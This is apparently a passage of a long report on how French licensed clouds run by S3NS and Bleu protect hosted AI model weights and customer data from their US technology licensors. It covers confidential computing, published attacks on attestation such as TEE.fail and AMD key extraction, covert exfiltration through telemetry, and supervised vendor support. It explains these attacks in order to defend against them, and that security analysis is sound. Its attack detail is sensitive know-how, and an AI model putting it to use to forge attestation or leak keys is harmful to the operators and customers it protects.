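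Microsoft has put OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its clouds for secret and top secret US government data, according to its *Azure Government* blog. Microsoft runs those clouds itself, so they aren't a precedent for giving a partner the weights. Corine de Bilbao told the Assemblée nationale that Microsoft's customers could use AI models in fully disconnected environments, and that its public cloud offers more than 11,000 models. Her opening statement didn't name any models that Bleu would host.

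There is little point in stealing an open model's weights from S3NS, because anyone can download them, but someone could still tamper with them. If a hospital trains an open model further on its patient records, the resulting weights are worth stealing, partly because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

### When the owner distrusts the operator

If Gemini comes to S3NS, its weights will arrive as a kind of update, and S3NS's administrators could copy them. The model cost Google a great deal to train, and Google has no staff in the building who could notice the copying.

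Google could encrypt the weights so that they can be decrypted only on a protected machine running an approved program. S3NS's inspectors open other updates in quarantine, but they couldn't do that with the encrypted weights. They would lose little, because inspecting weights reveals so little, and they could still test the running model. ANSSI would have to decide whether such testing is enough for SecNumCloud.

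Google and S3NS would also have to agree on who holds the key. If a Google server in the United States had to release it each time the model started, Google could stop the model by refusing, but if S3NS held the key, S3NS could copy the weights. Confidential computing is meant to solve this by keeping the key on site and letting only the approved program use it. When Google and NVIDIA announced Gemini for customers' own data centres in April 2025, they said NVIDIA's confidential computing would protect the model.

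Another possible source of friction is a deadline for installing updates. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require customers to install each new software release within 30 days of notice. If similar terms covered Gemini at S3NS, S3NS would have a month to test each new model before putting it into service. S3NS's contract may well differ, since Google says that Thales alone decides what goes into production.

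The laboratory in our example may distrust both companies. S3NS's staff control the machines, and Google, which may be a competitor, wrote the code that handles the weights. S3NS is the more direct threat, as it is with the control plane, and Google would also have to get a terabyte of weights out of an isolated cloud. A French laboratory that trusts Thales may consider that enough protection, but a US laboratory may see Thales, whose largest shareholder is the French state, as the bigger risk.

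### Firmware in four places

Beneath all this software is the firmware, which the makers of the individual parts usually sign.

| Part | Who usually signs its firmware | What tampered firmware could do |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Server manufacturer, or the cloud company for its own designs | Restart the server, or install other firmware |
| Processor | Intel or AMD | Read or change anything the server processes |
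| Network card | Card manufacturer, such as NVIDIA or Broadcom | Copy or redirect traffic, and possibly read main memory |
| Accelerator | NVIDIA | Read or change the weights while the model runs |

Secure boot and attestation both check this firmware. In secure boot, a small program fixed permanently in the chip checks the signature on the next program before starting it, and that program checks the one after. If a signature is wrong, the part doesn't start. In attestation, the hardware records a hash of each program it loads, signs the list with a key built into the chip and sends it to whoever asks. The recipient then decides whether to trust the machine.

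On an H100, the first program to run checks the firmware of a security controller, which then checks the firmware of the controller that manages the rest of the chip. Some boards add a separate chip from the US company Microchip that also checks the first stage. NVIDIA publishes little about this process, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* from patents, a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer and the messages between the driver and the chip.

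Gu and colleagues also tested how much of an H100 a hostile administrator could still see with the chip's protections on. They read all of the roughly four million positions through which a server can normally inspect and configure the chip. Almost all returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Outsiders can't tell what most of these values mean, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them.

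Thales says that access to source code helps S3NS audit "all software and hardware layers". Google can show S3NS its own code but may not have the right to share NVIDIA's or AMD's. Some firmware is also encrypted, so inspectors can't read the binary directly, and it runs on small separate processors that ordinary monitoring tools don't reach. The first program a chip runs can't be replaced, so any flaw in it remains for the life of the chip.

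NVIDIA's main accelerator firmware usually comes packaged with its driver, so at S3NS it should pass through quarantine with other updates. S3NS can refuse a new version, but it can't install a version it has built from source, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. This limits Google Cloud's statement, discussed earlier, that the local partner controls "all cryptographic roots of trust". The partner may control every key that Google would otherwise hold, but it doesn't control the signing keys of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA.

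Chip makers have opened some of their firmware to outsiders. In 2022, Google's security teams reviewed the security controller in AMD's processors with AMD and found several vulnerabilities. AMD published part of the controller's code in 2023. A customer as large as Google can get such access more easily than S3NS can, so S3NS still benefits from Google's knowledge of the hardware.

### Two flaws in AMD's checks

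Google's researchers also found EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor's operation. The processors used a weak hash when checking signatures, so someone with administrator rights on a server could load microcode that AMD had never signed. AMD disclosed the flaw's effect on confidential computing in February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* reports that the flaw affected five generations of AMD processors, Zen 1 to Zen 5.

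AMD fixed the flaw with a microcode update and, on some machines, new firmware for the security controller. Customers with a confidential virtual machine can check its attestation report to see whether the operator has installed the fix, so they don't have to rely on the operator's word.

The second flaw undermines the attestation report itself. It affects AMD's Milan EPYC processors, the first to support the company's current form of confidential computing. AMD expected that security flaws would be found in old firmware, so it made the key that signs attestation reports depend on the firmware version.

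Each chip contains a secret number, R. To get the seed for firmware version v, the chip applies a hash function to R 255 − v times. Version 10 therefore needs 245 rounds and version 11 needs 244. Anyone with the seed for version 11 can hash it once more to get the seed for version 10, but nobody can reverse a hash to go from 10 to 11. An attacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore be unable to sign a report claiming to run new firmware. (AMD repeats the process for several layers of firmware.)

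Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted R using only software. They put firmware with an old flaw on a test server, used the flaw to run their own code on the security controller, and exploited missing protection around where the chip stores R. With R, an attacker can compute the key for any version and sign a report for firmware the machine isn't running.

AMD told Shen and Qin that it saw no need to act on the second step, because it depended on the first, which used a known flaw. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, its public notice about the first step, AMD says that firmware released since 2021 prevents it. Shen and Qin point out that the program built permanently into the chip doesn't stop anyone from reinstalling older firmware.

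AMD's answer is reasonable for a company protecting its own servers from outsiders, who would first need deep control of a machine. It is much less convincing for confidential computing, which is meant to protect against the server's administrator too. An administrator can normally replace a server's firmware, and the researchers did so in their experiment through the server's management controller. A model owner that wants protection from the operator should therefore not rely on attestation from a Milan processor.

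Milan is an older EPYC generation, and Google's H100 machines use Intel processors. But AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a flaw in the next two EPYC generations that could let a malicious hypervisor undo recent changes in a protected machine's memory and corrupt its data.

### How confidential computing protects the weights

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts main memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets. The weights are readable only inside the processor while it works on them, so an administrator who copies the memory gets encrypted data. This would prevent Google's hypervisor and S3NS's administrators from reading our laboratory's weights in memory, where the weights are most exposed.

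The hard part is getting the key for the weights into the right machine. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) describes the usual method. The server first loads a starting program, which can't contain any secrets because the server can read it. The processor computes the program's hash and puts it in a signed report, along with details of the chip and its firmware. The report can also contain a fresh key for a secure connection.

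The laboratory's key server, which should be outside the operator's control, checks the signature, the hash and whether the firmware is recent enough. It sends the key for the weights over the secure connection only if all three checks pass. The program in the virtual machine can then fetch the encrypted files and decrypt them.

The accelerator needs its own check, so the virtual machine requests a signed report from the H100, along with a chain of certificates that leads back to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses one NVIDIA service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and compares the report with reference values from another. An isolated cloud would need a controlled connection to these services or a local copy of their data. This gives NVIDIA a possible way to stop a model from starting. If NVIDIA revoked a certificate, a key server set to reject revoked certificates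 would not release the weights the next time the model started, though a model already running would continue.

Once both reports pass, the virtual machine and the H100 agree on keys for the PCIe connection. The processor encrypts each piece of the weights before it leaves protected memory, and the H100 decrypts it on arrival.

| Where the weights are | Ordinary machine | Confidential mode with H100s | Confidential mode with Blackwell |
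|---|---|---|---|
| Server's main memory | Readable by the hypervisor | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe connection | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | Unencrypted | Unencrypted, but closed to the server | Encrypted |
| Connections between accelerators | Unencrypted | Unencrypted | Encrypted |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the gaps in the H100 and the protections that NVIDIA added later. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says that weights on Blackwell systems, the generation after the H100, are protected the whole time, including in accelerator memory and while moving between accelerators.

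This difference matters for a model as large as our laboratory's, which needs 16 H100s. The laboratory could either leave the fast connections between them unencrypted or route that traffic through the processor, which is slower. The traffic consists mainly of intermediate results, so someone tapping it would learn about customers' questions more easily than about the weights. Eight Blackwell accelerators in one machine have enough memory for the whole model. But the accelerators S3NS offered in March 2026 were H100s, and Patience listed confidential virtual machines among the services still waiting for ANSSI's qualification.

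Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the H100's protected mode. The commands between the driver and the accelerator were encrypted, but much of the surrounding information was not, so an attacker who controlled the server could follow the activity and might be able to repeat or reorder commands. They found no way to read the weights in the transfers they could examine. They couldn't assess the path that ordinary AI programs use most, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source.

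Confidential computing doesn't prevent anyone from stopping the model. S3NS can still switch off the server or delete the encrypted files.

### The licensor's code inside the protected machine

Confidential computing keeps the hypervisor out of the protected area, but the firmware that starts the virtual machine runs inside it, and the cloud company usually supplies that firmware. At S3NS, Google would write it. A backdoor in the firmware would sit inside the protected area with the weights, so the processor would not stop it from reading them.

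ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud provider let customers check every program involved in starting a confidential virtual machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google publishes the binary of its public cloud's startup firmware and signs the binary's hash, so customers can confirm they got the version Google intended. However, Google doesn't publish the source code, and outsiders can't reproduce the build.

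The server also gives each new virtual machine a description of its hardware, which can include small programs that the operating system runs. Researchers have inserted their own code into a protected machine this way. According to the post, Google does not sign reference values for these descriptions, so a customer has nothing to compare them with. In a licensed cloud, either company might use this method, since Google writes the software that produces the description and S3NS runs it.

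S3NS could do better than the public cloud here. If its access to Google's source code covers the starting firmware, its engineers can read code that other customers can't. They could also publish the expected values for the hardware descriptions, so that a laboratory's key server could reject any other values.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 two groups of researchers showed that someone who can open a server can defeat these protections cheaply. Their attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, both use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM redirects memory addresses to gain access to protected data. TEE.fail records the encrypted data as it travels to and from memory.

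Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time, so an observer who records the encrypted data can recognise repeated values and gradually build a dictionary that links them to their meaning. TEE.fail used this to extract a key that signs attestation reports. Other researchers had already extracted model weights in 2024 by a related method called HyperTheft, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

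The TEE.fail device costs under $1,000 to build from standard components, SecurityWeek reported. It works with DDR5, the current type of server memory, while Battering RAM worked only with the older DDR4. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A technician at S3NS working with an administrator would have both physical access to the server and control of its operating system, while a Google engineer in California would have neither.

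TEE.fail also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's accelerators, because that attestation relies on the confidential virtual machine being genuine. An attacker with a forged processor report could convince a model owner that an accelerator is working in protected mode when it isn't.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attack doesn't change the company's position that its technology isn't designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. The notice covers Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6. Google's H100 machines use fourth-generation Xeons, so S3NS's are probably affected. According to the Ritual post, AMD took the same position and planned no firmware update.

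An update would not solve the underlying problem either. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the chip makers would have to change the encryption hardware inside the processor. They know how to do this, since an earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks by encrypting data differently each time the processor wrote it. Servers already in use will stay vulnerable until they are replaced.

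*TEE Anchor* also notes that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, and this applies to any machine inside S3NS's buildings. But an attacker might not need to enter them. The attacker could buy a server with the same type of processor, extract its signing key at home and forge a report that the server is running our laboratory's program. If the laboratory's key server checks only that the report comes from a genuine Intel chip, it will send the attacker the key for the weights. The attacker would then need only a copy of the encrypted files, which might be easier to steal because people assume they are useless without the key.

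The defence is to also check which chip signed the report. S3NS could give the laboratory a signed list of the processors in its data centres, and the key server could refuse all others. The Ritual post says Google's public cloud had no such guarantee for its ordinary confidential virtual machines. Intel has designed a standard way for operators to vouch for their processors, but hadn't released the tools for it when the post appeared. A list kept by S3NS protects the laboratory from outsiders but not from S3NS itself, which has physical access to every processor on the list.

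### ANSSI and the vendors

ANSSI concludes that confidential computing can't protect data against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It advises customers who distrust their cloud provider to choose one they trust or use their own hardware in a place they control. ANSSI also says the technology isn't enough to meet SecNumCloud's requirements for protection from non-European law, so Microsoft or Google can't qualify simply by encrypting customers' memory.

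ANSSI bases this on a decade of successful attacks and the lack of any independent security certification for this use of the technology. It adds that few customers have the expertise to set it up properly. The researchers disclosed TEE.fail four weeks after ANSSI's paper came out, and the disclosure strengthened the agency's case.

Vendors argue that customers are safer with confidential computing than without it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, presents a hardware boundary with attestation as the minimum foundation for AI systems. Microsoft offers confidential virtual machines at every level of US government classification and says they help reduce exposure to insiders. These organisations have products to sell or promote, but the US government's use of such machines for secret data shows that at least one demanding customer finds them worthwhile.

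The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. ANSSI also recommends turning on confidential virtual machines where available, because they make some attacks harder. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, is more sceptical than some of its critics about treating the cloud provider as fully untrusted, which she calls a bad idea in a statement quoted in the Ritual post. She thinks the technology is useful because it makes handing over customers' data too expensive.

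Her argument fits a licensed cloud well. An S3NS administrator can copy an ordinary virtual machine's memory with a few commands. To copy a confidential one's memory, the administrator would have to find a new software flaw or open the server with a colleague's help, and both leave more traces. This greatly improves protection against a bribed employee, but less so against S3NS acting as a company, which can give its staff as much time with the machine as they need.

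ANSSI notes that confidential computing assumes an honest manufacturer, so it offers no protection from someone who obtains the secret keys that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA put in their chips. The Ritual post speculates that Intel and AMD keep copies of such keys, which nobody outside the companies can easily check. For a European customer worried about US influence, the technology partly replaces trust in one US company with trust in two others.

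### RAND's security levels

The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most professional attackers who make a moderate effort. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable intelligence services, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

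No one appears to have published a RAND level for S3NS or Bleu. SecNumCloud and RAND's levels measure different things, so a SecNumCloud qualification can't be converted into a RAND level. SecNumCloud's controls on staff, networks and administration should help a great deal with levels 2 and 3. Level 3 is difficult because of insiders. To the laboratory, an S3NS administrator is an insider, and may be able to read the weights on an ordinary virtual machine. Confidential computing would make a claim to level 3 much easier to defend.

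It would not be enough for level 4, because an intelligence service can afford a $1,000 device and can try to recruit a technician. RAND recommends confidential computing for weights, but on hardware that resists physical attacks and runs only audited code. Today's processors don't meet the first condition, and the second is hard for customers to verify on current cloud services.

RAND also advises developers to keep their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Hosting weights in partner-run clouds increases that number. If Google put the same Gemini weights in its own data centres, at S3NS and at several other partners, a thief could target the site with the weakest security, however well Google protected its own. Google could limit the damage by giving partners only smaller or older models, but customers would then lose some of what attracted them to its technology.

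## What flows back to the vendor: telemetry, crash reports and support sessions

A licensor needs to know how its software behaves to fix it, so information also has to leave a licensed cloud. In its own data centres, Google can automatically collect telemetry (operating data, logs and crash reports) from every machine. At S3NS, the partner must approve everything sent to Google, according to Google Cloud.

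Telemetry can reveal secrets by accident, and malicious code can use it to send secrets out, as the SolarWinds attackers did when they disguised their messages as usage reports.

### What a cloud normally sends to its vendor

The least sensitive data are performance counters, which measure things like processor load, disk delays and temperature. They contain no customer files, but they reveal what customers are doing. Sixteen accelerators running at full power day and night for three weeks are probably training a model. If their load instead rises at nine every weekday morning, office workers are probably using one.

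Logs list events, usually with revealing details. The entry for a failed upload might include the customer's account, a network address and a file name such as "tumour-model-final-weights". Programmers sometimes log whole requests while looking for a bug and forget to turn this off afterwards, so any password in a request ends up in the log.

Crash dumps are the most dangerous data sent back to the vendor. A dump of the storage software could contain data keys and pieces of files from several customers. A dump of a whole server could contain everything its ordinary virtual machines had in memory. NVIDIA's debugging tools can also save an accelerator's memory, so a dump from one H100 could hold up to 80 gigabytes, including that accelerator's share of a model's weights. Microsoft's first theory about the Storm-0558 key was that it had leaked in a crash dump, though the company never found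 a dump containing it.

Billing data show who the customers are and how much they use. Licence checks reveal less, but they can stop a service. Some commercial programs regularly contact the vendor's server to confirm that the customer has paid, and shut down if they go too long without an answer. ANSSI requires the operator to keep its software licences valid but has no specific rule on how the software may check them.

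Broken hardware can also carry data out. Before returning a disk to its manufacturer, the operator must ensure any customer data on it is encrypted or overwritten.

### Block, filter, round or send by hand

As with incoming updates, SecNumCloud requires the operator to be able to inspect everything that leaves the technical infrastructure, such as billing data and the logs needed to investigate a fault, and to remove anything that could expose customers' data.

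The operator must also keep infrastructure logs and other technical data in the European Union and prevent non-EU suppliers from accessing them. Yet the outbound rule clearly allows for some logs to leave. The standard doesn't specify how much an operator must remove from a log before it stops counting as protected technical data.

S3NS could block all telemetry. Google would still learn about most bugs from its own data centres, which run much of the same software, but it might never learn about a bug that occurs only in France.

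Filtering misses some sensitive information. A filter can easily remove email addresses or account numbers from a log because they follow known patterns. Crash dumps are harder to filter because a 32-byte encryption key looks like any other random data. However, software that uses AES-256 encryption usually keeps an expanded, 240-byte version of the key in memory, and each part of it can be calculated from the parts before. A search program can detect this pattern, so S3NS could use one to remove keys from a dump, but a thief could also use one to find them. Such a program would not detect other sensitive data, such as a customer's medical notes.

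Rounding and averaging work well for removing messages hidden in performance counters. Suppose a hidden function in the licensor's code changes the last digits of 100,000 counters, which S3NS sends once a minute. Hiding four bits in each counter would let it send 400,000 bits a minute. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take 38 years to send, but a 32-byte key would fit in 64 counters and be sent within the first minute. If S3NS sent rounded hourly averages instead, the rounding and averaging would destroy a message hidden in the last digits.

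Keeping crash dumps in France is probably the safest choice. S3NS's engineers have Google's source code, so they could open a dump themselves and send Google only a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running when the program failed. A stack trace is a few kilobytes, and a person can read it before sending it. This process is slow, and the cause of the crash may be in the data the engineers left out.

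### What the companies have disclosed

| Flow | S3NS | Bleu |
|---|---|---|
| Performance data and logs | S3NS approves what leaves; contents undocumented | Undocumented |
| Crash dumps | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Billing | Run by S3NS, not connected to Google Cloud | Run by Bleu |
| Licence checks | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Customer support | Local staff only | Bleu's own staff |
| Help from the licensor's engineers | No "direct access" for "standard" Google operators; procedure undocumented | Procedure undocumented |

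Google Cloud adds that customers' consumption does not appear in Google's console. S3NS presumably has to report some usage to Google to settle the licence fee, but it could report a monthly total without naming customers.

The security logs go to the French side. Victor Vuillard of S3NS told Thales that S3NS's own security operations centre and a second one at Thales both watch S3NS's systems for abnormal behaviour. Thales therefore probably receives detailed information about S3NS's infrastructure. Google's code writes many of these logs, so a malicious component could omit its own actions. SecNumCloud partly compensates by requiring probes at every connection to outside systems and public networks, which can detect traffic missing from the logs.

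Philippe Limantour of Microsoft France told the Assemblée nationale that Bleu can serve, support and bill its customers entirely on its own. His statement covers the business relationship, but not what happens to a crash dump from Microsoft's software when Bleu's engineers can't explain it.

Bleu's customers may also send data to Microsoft themselves. Orange Business describes customers who connect Bleu to Microsoft's public cloud, and warns that securing identities across the two takes significant work. Bleu's isolation also doesn't cover the laptops its customers use. If Word crashes while a civil servant has a document stored on Bleu open on a Windows laptop, Windows may send Microsoft a report containing part of that document, unless the ministry has turned such reports off.

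### Why a rate limit protects weights better than keys

A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 9 days to send at 10 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. An operator that limits the whole outbound channel to 1 megabit a second therefore has about three months to notice the theft. Rounded counters and short error reports should fit easily within that limit.

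No practical rate limit can stop a 32-byte key from leaking. The key is 256 bits and fits in a single network packet, and even at one bit per second the whole key would leak in under five minutes.

If an encryption key leaked to Google in a crash dump, Google could use it only if it also had a copy of the encrypted disk, which is in France. The leak would matter much more if an outside attacker had already stolen an encrypted backup. S3NS can reduce this risk by replacing the keys after a leak, though the old key will still open any copy the attacker already has.

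A key that signs login tokens is more dangerous, because a thief could use it to log in as the customer and download the weights through the customer's own internet connection, where the limit on telemetry doesn't apply. Signing keys should therefore stay in hardware security modules, which keep them out of memory dumps.

Rate limits also give less protection to small models. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own patients may store only the changes, in an add-on file of perhaps 200 megabytes, which would take 27 minutes to transfer at 1 megabit a second. A thief can also shrink a large model by storing each number less precisely. Halving the size of a terabyte model would cut the transfer time from 93 days to about 46. S3NS could add a daily limit. At 100 megabytes a day, even the shrunken model would take almost 14 years to transfer, but the hospital's file would take only two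 days.

All of this depends on who controls the equipment that enforces the limit. S3NS runs the Boundary Proxy, but Google Cloud presents it as part of its own product, so Google may have written the software that checks what goes to Google. An independent device behind the proxy that only counts bytes would be a cheap precaution.

### How supervised support works

Sometimes a log isn't enough, and the licensor's engineer needs to try things on the faulty system. The engineer can either connect through a gateway while a local employee watches and can block any command, or stay disconnected and tell the local employee what to type.

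SecNumCloud has detailed rules for the first arrangement. Anyone who gets access to infrastructure components for remote diagnosis or maintenance must be in the European Union. Those who haven't passed the operator's background checks must connect through a secure gateway, while an employee who has passed them supervises in real time and can demand explanations. The operator must log the session as administrative activity and revoke access when it ends. The customer must explicitly agree before any work that requires their data.

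A Google engineer in Dublin could therefore work on S3NS's machines under supervision, but one in California could not. The standard does allow some customer support from outside the EU if the operator documents the tasks and controls them from within the EU.

The second arrangement is harder to regulate because the engineer never gets access. The rules on remote maintenance apply to people who connect to the system. When an engineer in California dictates commands over the phone, only the S3NS employee who types them connects, and that employee has passed all the checks. Google may still be the one deciding which commands to run.

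Strubel told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale that 5G suppliers have to work directly on the network, so France has to exclude some of them, whereas a European company can operate foreign cloud technology itself. That distinction holds only as long as the operator can solve serious problems without giving the supplier access to the system, or at least understands what the supplier is doing there.

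### Digital escorts in the US defence cloud

Microsoft relied on the second arrangement for nearly a decade in its cloud for the US Defense Department. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft engineers in China were helping maintain the department's systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances, to enter the engineers' commands.

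An engineer would briefly describe the job, such as changing a firewall or installing a bug fix, and the escort would copy and paste the commands into the government cloud. The systems held the most sensitive data below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

Many escorts couldn't judge what they were pasting. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said the escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

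Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that it trained escorts to protect data and use the relevant commands. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who says he helped develop the escort idea, pointed to safeguards such as audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. Audit logs help investigators only after a key or file has been stolen, and only if someone understands the commands recorded in them.

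Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts, but the Defense Department's IT agency didn't know about them until ProPublica asked. A Microsoft security plan that ProPublica later obtained didn't mention the operations in China or foreign engineers. ProPublica also found that Microsoft used a similar system in another US government cloud, whose users included the Justice Department's antitrust division.

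Microsoft announced in July 2025 that it would stop using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. ProPublica reported that the department sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. In September the department barred its cloud suppliers from using staff based in China.

ProPublica showed that the escort system gave spies an opportunity, but it reported no case of a spy using it. Moving the engineers out of China solves only part of the problem, because an escort who can't understand an engineer's script can't check it, wherever the engineer is.

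### When the operator needs help quickly

S3NS starts from a better position than Microsoft's US escorts did. Its engineers run the cloud every day and can read Google's source code. They also have more reason to refuse when an engineer asks them to type something, because that engineer works for a different company. Microsoft's escorts and the engineers instructing them worked for the same supplier and shared an interest in getting the job done.

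An outage would put the most pressure on this arrangement. In June 2025 a faulty policy change crashed part of the control plane in Google's own cloud worldwide. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within about 40, although some services took hours to recover. If a similar fault stopped S3NS, its staff would have to find it in software they hadn't written while hospitals and government departments waited. If a Google expert offered a 300-line repair script, the staff would find it very hard to refuse, and few people could check it properly in ten minutes.

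S3NS could prepare for this by reviewing common diagnostic and repair scripts in advance, so that staff would only need to confirm that a script hadn't changed. For anything new, it could let the Google engineer work without restrictions in the quarantine environment, then study the repair there before running it in production. But some faults appear only under real customers' workloads, so the quarantine environment won't always reproduce them.

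Commands that only read a system's status need less checking than ones that change it, but their output still has to pass through the outbound filter. For changes, one employee could type while a second, who knows that part of the system, explains aloud what each command will do. If nobody can explain a command, S3NS has to choose between a longer outage and an unknown risk to its customers' data. S3NS would do better to decide in advance who makes that choice.

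Google Cloud says vetted local experts handle all technical support for clouds like S3NS's, but doesn't say what they do when they can't solve a problem. SecNumCloud requires the customer's service agreement to state whether the operator allows remote access for administration or support, so a customer can at least check this before signing.

### Monitoring and locating the chips

Hardware makers want operating data too. Many servers and storage systems can "call home", automatically reporting a failing part to the manufacturer. On an isolated network these reports don't reach the manufacturer, so the operator has to notice the fault and order a replacement.

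In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional software for monitoring large groups of its accelerators. A program on each machine sends measurements such as power use, temperature, load and errors to a service hosted by NVIDIA, where the owner can view them. NVIDIA said it would publish the program's source code and that the program could read data but not change how the chips work. S3NS doesn't need this service to monitor its H100s, because NVIDIA also offers monitoring tools that run entirely on the operator's own network.

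The same software can help show where a chip is. The US government restricts exports of advanced accelerators, particularly to China, and wants to detect smuggling. In a location check, a server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with its built-in key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Paris gets the answer back after a round trip of 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 400 kilometres away. Someone could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem much closer.

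Such a check would fit badly with S3NS's rules. If the answer had to wait an hour for approval at the boundary, it couldn't be used to measure distance, since a signal could circle the Earth thousands of times in that hour. S3NS would have to open a fast, automatic channel to an outside server or let someone put a trusted timing device inside its data centre. The messages could be tiny and follow a fixed format, so they would be no use for stealing weights. But the signature in each one is meant to look random, so S3NS couldn't easily tell if a tampered chip had put part of a key there instead.

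The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips before export, starting six months after it became law. Exporters would have to tell the US government if they learned that a chip had moved somewhere it shouldn't be or that someone had tampered with the check. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. As introduced, it applied to exports to any foreign country, so it would cover new accelerators for S3NS and Bleu as well as those at risk of reaching China.

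NVIDIA says its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors, and it has argued publicly against adding them. A location check doesn't need either, because it only reports where a chip is. But if the chip or its driver stopped working without a recent successful check, the check would become a way to stop a model. An operator that blocked the channel to protect its customers' data would then also disable its own accelerators.

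## Whether a government can order the vendor to use its access

A court can order Google or Microsoft to hand over data the company already holds, and US authorities demand such data thousands of times a year. A court might also try to make the company change its software so that someone can obtain data the company doesn't hold. Such orders are rare, and US judges have disagreed about whether the law allows them.

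If the separation between S3NS and Google works, Google holds almost nothing that belongs to S3NS's customers. A government that wanted a customer's files would then have to seek them from S3NS or get Google to change the code that S3NS runs.

### Possession, custody or control

In 2013, US prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that a US warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act before the Supreme Court could rule. The act requires providers of communications or cloud services to hand over customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

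The word "control" is hard to apply because a company can control files that another company keeps. Judges have defined it mostly in civil lawsuits, and their tests differ. In 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states refused to make a US accounting firm produce documents from its Swiss affiliate, because the US firm had no legal right to demand them. Federal courts in New York also consider whether a company has the practical ability to get a document. Google and Microsoft are both headquartered in the western states, but a prosecutor investigating a crime in New York could go to a court there.

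Under the western test, Google would control S3NS's data only if it had a legal right to it, and its 5% shareholding and observer's seat don't give it one. The licence contract might give it that right, but the contract isn't public. A clause letting Google audit usage records to check its fees could give it control of those records, but is unlikely to give it control of customers' files.

The New York test leaves more room for argument. If the companies' descriptions are right, Google has no accounts, staff or keys in S3NS's cloud. A prosecutor could still argue that writing the updates gives Google the practical ability to fetch the files. That would stretch the test a long way, because courts have usually asked whether a company could get documents by requesting them, not whether it could take them by tricking the company that holds them.

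| Item | Who has it | Could a US order to Google reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' files and model weights on S3NS | S3NS | Probably not |
| Master keys | S3NS or the customer | Probably not |
| Usage records at S3NS | S3NS | Perhaps, depending on the contract |
| Crash dumps and logs that S3NS has sent to Google | Google | Yes |
| Files the same customer keeps in Google's public cloud | Google | Yes |

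Once a crash dump reaches Google, a US court can order Google to hand it over, including any keys or pieces of files inside. This is another reason to open crash dumps in France. If customers divide their work between S3NS and Google's public cloud, only the work on S3NS is outside Google's control.

### Section 702

The CLOUD Act serves criminal investigations. For intelligence, the US government has relied heavily on section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their procedures to a secret court. If the court approves them, the government can direct providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad without seeking a separate order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823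 targets in 2025.

Congress widened the definition of a provider in April 2024. The old definition covered telecoms, email and cloud companies, and other communications companies with access to messages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the new one adds any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. Homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities are exempt. The New York Times reported that the change followed secret rulings in favour of a data-centre company that didn't fit the old definition.

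Google already counted as a provider because of Gmail and its own cloud, so the question for S3NS is what Google can reach. "Access to equipment" is a looser test than control of data, and no public ruling has applied it to a company that only writes software for someone else's machines. If Google's engineers can't log in to S3NS's servers, Google doesn't seem to have access in the ordinary sense. A US maintenance company whose technicians replace disks at S3NS would fit the definition much better. The definition also covers a provider's individual employees, so in theory the US government could direct an American working as an S3NS administrator.

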